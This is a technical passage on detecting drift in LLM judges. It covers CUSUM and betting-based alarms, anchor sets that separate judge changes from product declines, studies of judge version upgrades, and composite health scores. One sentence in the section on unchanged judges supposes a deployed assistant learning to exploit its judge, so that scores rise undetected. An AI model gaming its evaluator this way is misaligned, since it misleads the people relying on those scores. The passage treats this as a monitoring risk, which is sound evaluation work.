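Manufacturers have long used control charts to watch a process continuously. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time:

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + x_i − T − k).

Here x_i is the latest value, T is the target, and k is a slack that absorbs small deviations. The chart signals a change when C exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the bank records how far its judge's daily average on the anchors lies above the usual level, and sets T = 0, k = 0.1 and h = 0.7.

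| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The alarm goes off on day 8, although no single day's deviation exceeded 0.4. A second chart with the signs reversed would detect a judge that had become harsher.

The software company SAS defines a chart's average run length as the expected number of samples before it signals. A team chooses h and k to make this number large while the process is on target and small after a shift. Some false alarms will still occur. If the on-target average is 10,000 conversations and the bank handles 1,000 a day, it will get a false alarm about every ten days.

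The Page–Hinkley test is similar but uses the running mean instead of a fixed target. The version in Menelaus, a Python library for detecting drift, subtracts the running mean and a slack term from each value and adds the result to a running sum. It signals a rise when the sum exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but causes more false alarms.

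Menelaus also multiplies the threshold by the running mean, which can cause false alarms when monitoring a judge. If the gap between judge and human scores averages slightly below zero, the threshold becomes negative. The test then signals as soon as its initial waiting period of 30 observations ends, whether or not anything has changed.

### A betting account that works as a test

Another kind of test stays valid no matter how often a team checks it. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains it as a game. An imaginary account starts with a balance of 1. Before each observation, part of the balance goes on a bet that pays off if a change has occurred. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the balance stays at 1 on average.

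By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. If an account in a fair game had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have more than 1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The limit covers the whole life of the account, so a team can check the account after every observation without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

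*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares conventional tests with a test designed for continuous inspection, using 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. Tests ran after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The conventional tests raised far too many false alarms, while the continuous test kept its false alarm rate below 5%.

### The main monitor in *Who Drifted*

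Li runs two sets of these accounts, one on live traffic and one on an anchor set. On live traffic, a cheap judge scores every item, and a strong judge that costs eight times as much scores a random sample. All scores run from 0 to 1. The monitor corrects the cheap judge's errors with the sampled scores, a method known as prediction-powered inference. In its standard form, the estimate for an item is

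cheap score + (strong score − cheap score) / sampling rate

if the strong judge scored the item, and the cheap score otherwise. Suppose the cheap judge gives every item 0.8, the strong judge would give 0.5, and the sampling rate is 30%. Sampled items then get an estimate of −0.2 and the others 0.8, and the average is 0.5, the strong judge's score.

Each account bets that the average score for one rubric and one topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The main alarm goes off when any account reaches

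number of rubrics × number of topics / α.

With five rubrics, six topics and α = 0.1, the threshold is 300 because the permitted false-alarm risk is split across 30 accounts.

Separate accounts are necessary because pooling topics can hide a decline in one of them. If quality falls by 0.30 in one of six equally common topics, the overall average falls by 0.05, which is within the allowed margin. In Li's simulations of a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even with 30% of items sampled. Separate accounts detected the decline in about half of the runs with 20% sampling and in nearly three quarters with 30%.

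### The anchor account

Li chooses the anchors before monitoring starts and keeps them out of the main monitor's calibration. At a fixed interval, such as every fifth item in the stream, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The **gap statistic** puts the difference between judge and human on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

The baseline g₀ is the average of g over all the anchors when monitoring starts, so a judge that was always slightly generous doesn't cause an alarm. After each rescoring, the wealth of the account that bets on a harsher judge changes to

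new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (g₀ − g)].

A second account reverses the sign to bet on a more lenient judge. The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors and grows when their gaps have consistently moved in one direction. A cap on λ keeps the wealth from going negative. Suppose the baseline is 0.50, λ is 0.4, and the judge gives 0.50 to an anchor that a person labelled 0.75. Then g is 0.375, and the first account grows by 5%.

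There are two accounts for each rubric, so the anchor alarm goes off when any of them reaches

2 × number of rubrics / α.

For one rubric and α = 0.05, the threshold is 40. If the account's compound growth averages 5% per anchor, the alarm is raised after about 76 anchors (log 40 / log 1.05). That takes 380 conversations at one anchor for every five conversations, or 1,520 at one for every 20, which is about a day and a half of the bank's traffic.

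Halving α would double the threshold but add only about 14 anchors, because wealth compounds. Noise has a larger effect. If the account alternately gains 25% and loses 15%, it still gains 5% on average but compounds at only 3.1%, and the alarm takes about 122 anchors.

A later change can also take longer to detect. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that when a method bounds the chance of a false alarm over an unlimited period, its detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The delay may grow faster for Li's accounts, because λ depends on the average of past gaps. In the experiments, the judge changed after about 60 anchors. If the average covers the whole history, it takes about 60 more anchors to reach half the true shift. If the judge had changed after 6,000 anchors, it would take another 6,000.

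One remedy is to open a new betting account at every possible time of change and watch the one with the most money. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this as a betting version of CUSUM. Like an ordinary control chart, this method controls how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

### From two alarms to a verdict

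Li combines the two alarms with a guard window of W items:

- **none**, if neither alarm goes off;
- **judge**, if the anchor alarm goes off and the main alarm either never does or comes no more than W items before it;
- **system**, if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm has not gone off by W items later.

Suppose the main alarm goes off at item 600 and the anchor alarm at item 750. The verdict is "system" with W = 50 and "judge" with W = 300. A wide window also delays the response to a real decline, because with W = 300 the team must wait until item 900 to accept a "system" verdict.

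If the product and the judge both change, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main alarm can't be trusted once the judge has changed. The team needs to recalibrate the judge before checking the product again.

If only the product changes, the anchors are unaffected, so the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most α for any window width. Li also claims the reverse guarantee in the conclusion, that a changed judge is rarely mistaken for a worse product, but the proofs show only that the chance of this mistake depends on which alarm goes off first.

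The α limit also assumes an exact baseline. Li's simulations replay stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale for Yagubyan's judges. With that much noise, a baseline from scoring 200 anchors once would typically be off by 0.04 points. This error is small compared with most judge changes, but it would eventually cause a false alarm in a test that runs indefinitely. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the error.

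### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on assistant responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings, and then on summaries of Reddit posts with the same settings. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The strong judge scored 30% of the items, plus one anchor, from a set of 200, for every five items. Each alarm used α = 0.1, and the strict-prompt results in the table used W = 300.

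| What changed | Intended verdict | HelpSteer2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Product, in one topic | system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Judge, new version | judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge, stricter prompt | judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Judge, stricter prompt, and product | judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Silently switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics by 0.02 to 0.07. None of the runs ended in a "system" verdict, but this is weak evidence for the method because the main monitor detects only declines and, as Li acknowledges, a more lenient judge can't trigger it.

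The stricter prompt is a better test because it could make a healthy product look worse. Its instructions to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt lowered most of the same model's scores. The verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. In 53 of those 110, the product had also declined, so a team that fixed only the judge would have missed a real problem.

Li ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. They were a rolling z-test at the 5% level, which Li describes as the industry default, and a Page–Hinkley test with a threshold calibrated on 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 first and the result for the summaries second.

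| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting accounts | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The rolling z-test was fast, but in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs it raised an alarm before the judge had changed. The detection rates appear to exclude these early alarms, which would explain why the betting accounts' detection rate is 97% here but 60 of 60 in the previous table.

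Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low but mostly missed the new version. This may depend on its settings, because it can't detect a shift smaller than its slack, and the new version moved the gap statistic by at most 0.036. The betting accounts were also slow to detect such a small shift, with a median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2.

The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of this, the sampled strong scores for 30 and the anchors for 20. At Li's prices, monitoring 100,000 items would cost about $100 instead of $156, plus the human labels for the anchors. A version with less sampling and fewer anchors cost 21% as much as scoring every item with the strong judge, but it missed most product declines.

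### Why the anchor alarm has to be fast

A harsher judge lowers both the main scores and the anchor scores. If the main alarm goes off first and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the team will blame the product for a change in the judge. Li calls this the attribution race.

To test it, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a guard window of only 50 items. On HelpSteer2, with 200 anchors and a rescoring every five items, the anchor alarm took a median of 120 items, and the verdict was never "system". With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 items, the median rose to 420 items, and 48 of 60 runs ended in a "system" verdict even though only the judge had changed, as did 58 of 60 runs on the summaries.

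These two setups differ in both the number of anchors and the rescoring rate. The rate is probably more important for detection speed, because each rescoring provides one observation regardless of set size. A larger set is more likely to represent the judge's behaviour on other items. When Li kept 200 anchors and changed only the rate, the median delay under the stricter prompt fell from 830 items with a rescoring every 20 items to 430 with one every five.

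Sampling the strong judge more often can make attribution worse. With a rescoring every five items and W = 50, the share of runs that wrongly ended in a "system" verdict rose from 7% to 18% to 33% as the strong judge's sampling rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%. More sampling helps the monitor detect real declines, but it also speeds up the false alarm from a harsher judge. A team that increases sampling should also rescore anchors more often or widen the guard window. Widening the window from 50 to 300 items cut the wrong verdicts under the stricter prompt from 29 to 10 out of 120.

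The results on the summaries support this explanation. The stricter prompt lowered the summaries' scores by 0.10 to 0.23, more than on HelpSteer2, and the median delay of the anchor alarm fell from 370 to 205 items. With the wide window, all 120 verdicts were correct.

The anchor accounts pool all topics, so they are slower to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as loan questions. Li accepts this because splitting the anchors by topic would leave fewer observations per account and raise the threshold. The accounts also track only the average gap, which may not move if a new judge overrates bad replies and underrates good ones by the same amount. Zhang and Yang show that judge versions can differ in how finely they separate items, not only in how harsh they are.

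### An unchanged judge on new kinds of output

Frozen anchors miss errors that an unchanged judge makes on new kinds of output. Li's main monitor doesn't catch them either, because it treats the strong judge's scores as the truth. If the bank's assistant learns to exploit the judge, the scores rise while the anchor gap stays flat, and the verdict is "none".

A "system" verdict also covers several possible causes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can start in users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy. The strong judge's average could also fall because the judge underrates a good but unfamiliar style of reply.

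Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, show that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people. They used GPT-5.4 nano to rate an online shop's chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and updated the judge's prompt at scheduled points. After item 214, they abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream. In one setup, the judge's average error rose from 0.37 points over the 51 items before the change to 0.66 over the 51 items after it. The model and prompt stayed the same across both periods, so anchors from before the change would not have revealed the increase.

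Harder items can't fully explain the rise. The tuned prompt had 58% less error than the original prompt before the change and 12% more after it, which suggests that tuning had fitted the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations.

Kleinkop and colleagues also used fresh human labels to time prompt updates, making one whenever the average error over the latest 20 labelled items reached 0.4. This lowered the error over the whole stream to 0.47, compared with 0.53 for scheduled updates. The rule has no limit on false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary prompt update. The researchers also assumed that an accurate human score arrived immediately for every item, which rarely happens in a live product.

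*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a judge at Netflix for which weekly human ratings provide fresh labels on a smaller scale. At least three people rate each text, and the team checks the judge separately on newly added titles. No alarm went off during the five-week live test, so the team has tested its response to drift only offline.

### Ageing and leaked anchors

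The labels on an anchor set can go out of date. If the bank shortens its refund period, a reply labeled acceptable in January may now be wrong. When the bank updates the judge's rubric, the judge will correctly reject that reply, and the anchor alarm may go off because the verdict no longer matches the label. If the bank forgets to update the rubric, the judge's verdict will still match the old label, and the alarm won't go off even though both are wrong.

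Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically against the current standard. The team then needs a new baseline, but it should first confirm that the judge is still sound, because a baseline from a drifted judge would hide the drift. Each restart of the accounts brings a new risk of a false alarm. With α = 0.1 and four restarts in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%.

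Anchors also lose their value if they leak into the judge's development. Tuning the judge's prompt on them can improve the scores on those items without improving any others. Netflix adds each week's labelled texts to the data it uses to tune the judge, but then tests it on the next week's sample. A team with a permanent anchor set has no new sample to test on, so it has to keep the anchors out of prompt tuning, worked examples and training data.

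## What changes when one judge model replaces another

An anchor alarm can show that a judge has changed, but often the team already knows because it is replacing the judge with a newer version. It then has to decide whether its old scores, pass marks and rankings still hold. Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of judge versions and found that two of the new versions were more lenient on average, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are simply harsher. A team could correct for a uniformly harsher judge by shifting the scale, but some of the changes they found can't be corrected that way.

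### Three changes with the same mean

Zhang and Yang write the score that version v of a judge gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) lists how well item x does on each criterion, w_v holds the weights of the criteria, b_v is an offset, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the weighted total into a final score. A new offset moves all scores in the same direction (a change of **origin**). New weights can change how the items rank (a change of **order**). A flatter g_v gives different items nearly the same score (a loss of **resolution**).

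Suppose the bank's old judge scores a reply by averaging its accuracy and its warmth. The last three columns show three possible replacements.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Old judge | Origin: adds 1 | Order: counts only accuracy | Resolution: always gives 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
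| E | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean | | | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three replacements raise the mean by one point. The judge that adds 1 and the judge that counts only accuracy produce the same five numbers, so their score histograms are identical. With a pass mark of 6, both pass reply C, which the old judge failed, and agree with the old judge on the other four replies. To tell the two apart, the team has to compare the old and new scores for each reply.

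Raising the pass mark to 7 restores the team's old decisions only with the judge that adds 1, which passes D and E as the old judge did. The judge that counts only accuracy passes C and E, and the judge that always gives 6 fails everything.

### Why recalibration repairs only a change of origin

To recalibrate, a team looks for a function h that translates old scores into new ones. If only the offset has changed, h adds 1. More generally, Zhang and Yang prove that an increasing h exists whenever the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number c:

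h(s) = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new).

Applying the inverse function g_old⁻¹ undoes the old judge's scale, and subtracting the old offset then recovers the weighted total. The rest of the formula applies the new judge's multiplier, offset and scale.

If the criteria's relative weights change, an increasing function can no longer convert the old judge's scores into the new judge's. For example, if one reply has two more points of accuracy and three fewer points of warmth than another, the old judge scores it half a point lower, but the judge that counts only accuracy scores it two points higher. Such reversed pairs always exist if the items vary enough, and an increasing function can't reverse the order of any pair.

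Even a more complicated function couldn't convert the old judge's scores into the new judge's. Suppose the old judge gives a 5 both to a reply with accuracy 8 and warmth 2 and to one with accuracy 2 and warmth 8, while the new judge gives the first an 8 and the second a 2. Any function of the old score would assign both replies the same new score.

If the new judge has lost resolution and gives every response a 6, a function that maps every old score to 6 will match it perfectly but discard all the information in the old scores.

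### Three upgrades on frozen proposals

Zhang and Yang took their test items from *SoundnessBench*, a set of 1,099 real research proposals that Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled with the help of peer reviews. They froze a set of 348 proposals that were based on machine learning conference submissions. Of these, 48 were anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 chosen without regard to defects) and the other 300 formed a wider pool. The judges were open-weight models fixed to exact revisions, so no provider could change them during the study. Zhang and Yang locked the settings, prompts and analysis code before each of the six stages.

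In the table, shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in SD. Kendall's τ is roughly the share of pairs that the two versions rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
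| Shift on wider pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Kendall's τ between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen's shift towards leniency is well established. Its 95% interval excludes zero on both sets of proposals, and the shift remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The new version also separates clean from flawed proposals better. Zhang and Yang found that the old version had scored clean proposals too low, so some of the leniency corrected an earlier error.

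It is uncertain whether the new version of Gemma is stricter or more lenient overall. The interval on the wider pool runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter, and the anchor result is not significant after the correction. Although the average change is small, the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

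Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as the clearest sign that the ranking changed. It isn't conclusive alone, because a judge that kept the same ranking but used a wider range of scores would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The ranks are better evidence. When the same Gemma version scored the pool twice, τ between the two passes was 0.70 for the old version and 0.82 for the new one, compared with 0.51 between versions.

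Rescoring the proposals with the same version replaced 24% of the old Qwen's top 30% and 29% of the new Qwen's, so most of Qwen's 37% turnover could have come from scoring each proposal only once. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Total turnover in the comparison behind these estimates was 34% to 52%, not the 37% to 59% in the table, so the exact percentages depend on details of the analysis.

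### The collapse of Mistral's scores

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score. At most 7% could have scored higher, so more than three quarters of any top 30% had to come from the tied group, and the tie-breaking rule decided which ones were included. Switching to 3.2 replaced 59% of the old version's top 30%, not much less than the 70% that a random selection would replace on average. Rescoring with the old version replaced 38% of its own top 30%, so it was a noisy judge too.

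Some common health measures would have missed the collapse or shown an improvement. The mean score on the pool moved by less than half a standard deviation, much like an ordinary shift towards leniency. Repeatability rose (τ between two passes went from 0.34 to 0.76) because a judge that nearly always gives the same score will usually give it again on a second pass.

To find the cause, Zhang and Yang checked 252 responses. All contained a readable score, and the written explanations were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the new version listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones, while its predecessor had listed slightly more for the clean ones. The new version could therefore still tell the proposals apart to some extent, but its scores did not reflect this.

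The wording of the prompt was part of the problem. On the anchors, paraphrasing the prompt lowered the share of scores on the most common value from 90% to 65% and raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the predecessor's 0.94. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference.

The same model did not collapse when it reviewed 48 short Python programs, half of which contained an inserted bug. Only 31% of its scores fell on one value, and it separated correct from buggy programs almost as well as the old version did, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient. Teams therefore have to test a new judge with their own prompt and the kind of items they evaluate.

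### Attempts to close the gap

Zhang and Yang also tried to recalibrate the real scores by fitting a straight line to 24 anchors and applying it to other proposals. For Qwen, this turned an average gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to estimate a slope.

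Lines fitted to 80 random proposals from the pool did better, typically removing 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma. Individual scores were harder to correct, and even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the score changes only from 1.14 to 1.06 points for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. For Qwen, much of the remaining variation is probably noise, because repeated scoring gave quite different changes for the same proposal (a correlation of 0.25). Gemma's changes were much more stable (0.81), so recalibration left real differences between the versions uncorrected.

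Another possibility was that the new versions knew more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, the interval included zero, and irrelevant facts in the same format reduced the gap at least as much. A short list of the proposal's defects seemed to help with Qwen, but a preregistered replication with Mistral found no effect.

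In that experiment, when a clean proposal came with a list of defects from a different proposal, the old Qwen lowered the proposal's score by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30. An upgrade can therefore change how easily a judge is misled, as well as how strict it is.

The model with weights, offset and scale also treats the two versions' assessments of each criterion as identical, so it leaves out changes in those assessments. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' explanations for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. The assessments were substantially the same in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In the other cases, the new version had often found different defects. These percentages are uncertain because no person checked the comparisons.

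### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that a team run about 200 judge calls on a varied set of anchors before it adopts a new version. The team makes three checks in this order:

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores fall on one value, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Order | τ between the versions is lower than either version's τ with itself | Rescore the items with the new judge, or keep the old one |
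| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The order of the checks matters because recalibration can make the average look right even when the ranking has changed or the new judge gives almost everything the same score.

Zhang and Yang used conventional values for the thresholds but formalized them only after they had data from the fifth of the six stages, which included the Mistral collapse. The correct diagnoses for the original three pairs are therefore not an independent test. To get one, they froze the thresholds and applied the audit to two pairs of judges available through APIs. Each version scored each anchor three times.

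GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4. Separation was still high at 3.11, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions at a pass mark of 6, so the audit recommended recalibration. Zhang and Yang then had both versions score 220 proposals from the pool. The shift on these proposals was larger, at 0.73 SD, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. It couldn't improve agreement on which proposals were in the top 30%, because it applies an increasing function to the scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

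In the other pair, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash and separated the anchors slightly better. Disagreement was 16.7%, and the audit again recommended recalibration. Zhang and Yang did not rescore the pool with this pair, so it is unknown whether recalibration would have helped.

These tests cover only the separation and disagreement thresholds. Applied literally, the order check would have overridden the recommendation for the GPT pair. On the anchors, τ was 0.85 between versions but 0.89 and 0.92 within them. That difference is small for 48 items, but on the pool τ was 0.66 between versions and 0.82 between two passes of the new version. The check would also have required rescoring for Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin. A usable order check probably needs a minimum difference in τ, since with enough items it will detect even a slight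 change in weights.

The choice of anchors affects the result too. Using anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's. About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose the healthy judges, if they included both clean and flawed items. Of the random sets of eight, 62% contained only one kind, so the team couldn't calculate separation for them. Separation was also unreliable for the collapsed Mistral judge. Its value of 0.24 was so close to the threshold that only 51% of resampled anchor sets triggered the alarm. The share of scores on one value gave a much clearer warning. Zhang and Yang advise checking a larger pool whenever a result falls near a threshold.

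### Whether a newer judge is a better one

A large change in ranking can be an improvement. Among the six open-weight judges, Gemma 4's scores had the highest rank correlation with the reviewers' soundness ratings, at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A team that switched from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4 would have replaced 40% of the proposals in its top 30%, but probably with better ones. Comparing the new judge with the old one shows how much the ranking changed, but human labels are needed to tell which ranking is better.

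Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used human labels to compare two upgrade paths. One went through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They tested each step on three sets of paired answers. After correction for 18 tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a significant gain, and only on two of the sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

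The benefit of a larger judge also depended on the task. Going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar by 21.5 points but left it about the same on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. On a set of 200 technical answers graded on three levels, the larger model matched the human grade 53.0% of the time and the smaller one 59.5%, though the intervals overlap.

These results are weaker evidence that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. The statistical test compares the number of items that only the newer judge got right with the number that only the older one got right. If each judge was right on 40 items that the other got wrong, the test would show no difference, even though 80 verdicts had changed. A team that cares about individual verdicts should also count these changes.

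More accurate judges were generally less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax M2.7, the newest release tested. Repeated voting did not make up for a weak judge. A majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat the same errors.

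The software that reads the verdicts can also create an apparent change. In a debate experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, pairs of judges discussed their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first and last rounds. But the program recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fewer formatting errors instead of better judgement. A team that changes judges should log unreadable verdicts separately, since a new model may format its answers differently.

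A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge on a particular task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

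Related skills can improve much faster. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design a series of experiments and learn from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the expert baseline, using computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently. These results suggest that a team can't infer how well a model judges proposals from how well it carries out research. They don't show that the same model can design experiments well and judge proposals badly, because each benchmark had a different top model.

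*TASTE* is also too small to rank most models. It has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. A team would need roughly 385 labelled pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a judge with 50% accuracy and one with 60%, if the two judges' errors were independent.

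## Combining several measures into one score

By this point the bank could be plotting a dozen numbers for its judge, including J, the false positive rate, the noise variance and the gap on the anchor set. A manager who has to approve a release will want a yes-or-no answer on whether the judge is healthy. The team can combine the numbers into one score to provide that answer, but how they combine them determines which failures the score can reveal.

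The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes ten steps for combining measures into one score. It deals with indices that rank countries on subjects such as innovation, but most of the advice also applies to reward models and LLM judges. The most important steps here are choosing the components, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. A team that monitors a judge also has to set an alarm threshold, which a country ranking doesn't need.

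### Choosing the components

The OECD recommends defining what the composite should measure before looking at which data are available. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, an index of innovation performance should count new products but not research spending. Including the number of human labels collected each month in a judge's health score would be a similar mistake, because a month of heavy labelling would raise the score even if the judge's verdicts had become worse.

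Missing data is a bigger problem, because human labels are expensive and some months will have none. Suppose the judge scores 0.40 for agreement with people, 0.95 for repeatability and 0.90 for giving the same verdict when the answers are reordered. The average is 0.75. If nobody labels any replies the next month and the team averages only the other two components, the score rises to 0.925. Reusing last month's agreement figure avoids the jump but hides any change in agreement since then. Leaving the combined score blank until new labels arrive is safer.

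### Putting the components on a common scale

Kappa, a noise variance and a gap in points have different units, so a team can't add them directly. The OECD lists several ways to convert such measures to a common scale, and each has its own risk when used to track a judge over time.

| Method | Formula | Risk in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Position among the judges compared | All the judges can get worse together without any change in rank |
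| Standardisation | (value − mean) / standard deviation | Recomputing the mean every month removes the change the team is looking for |
| Min–max | (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | A tiny change looks large if past values were close together |
| Distance to a reference | value / reference value | A change in the reference looks like a change in the judge |

The team can avoid some of these problems by taking the mean, or the lowest and highest values, from a healthy baseline period and keeping them fixed.

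The choice of scale also affects how much each component counts in the combined score. If repeatability stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 during the baseline period, min–max scaling turns a fall from 0.96 to 0.94 into a fall from 1 to 0. Components can also differ in the score they give a judge that answers at random. With two possible answers, such a judge has a kappa of about 0 but a repeatability of about 0.5. Converting repeatability to 2 × repeatability − 1 brings both scores to about 0, but it also doubles the effect of repeatability on an arithmetic mean.

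### How far a strength can offset a weakness

The next table applies four combining rules to three invented judges. The even judge is mediocre at everything. The lopsided judge is very consistent but agrees poorly with people. The third judge passes every reply, so it is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts don't separate good replies from bad ones.

| | Even judge | Lopsided judge | Judge that passes everything |
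|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, above chance | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Repeatability | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to irrelevant changes | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With the arithmetic mean, a loss of 0.1 in one component cancels a gain of 0.1 in another, whatever their starting values. This is why the judge that passes everything, a type that *Who judges the judges?* (2026) calls "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid", scores close to the other two.

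The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n components, so it responds to proportional changes in them. If agreement halves, another component has to double to keep the score the same. When repeatability is already 0.95, it can't double, so a large fall in agreement always lowers the score. Small losses can still be hidden, since a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 in one component offsets a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in another.

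The product ranks judges in the same order as the geometric mean, but its size depends on the number of components. Three components of 0.9 have a product of 0.73, and ten have a product of 0.35. A team that adds a component therefore has to reset its alarm threshold.

Using the minimum as the combined score prevents high components from offsetting a low one. However, the minimum doesn't reflect changes in other components that stay above the lowest, and measurement noise biases it downward. Suppose ten components all have a true value of 0.9 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their minimum will average about 0.82, so a threshold of 0.85 would usually raise a false alarm.

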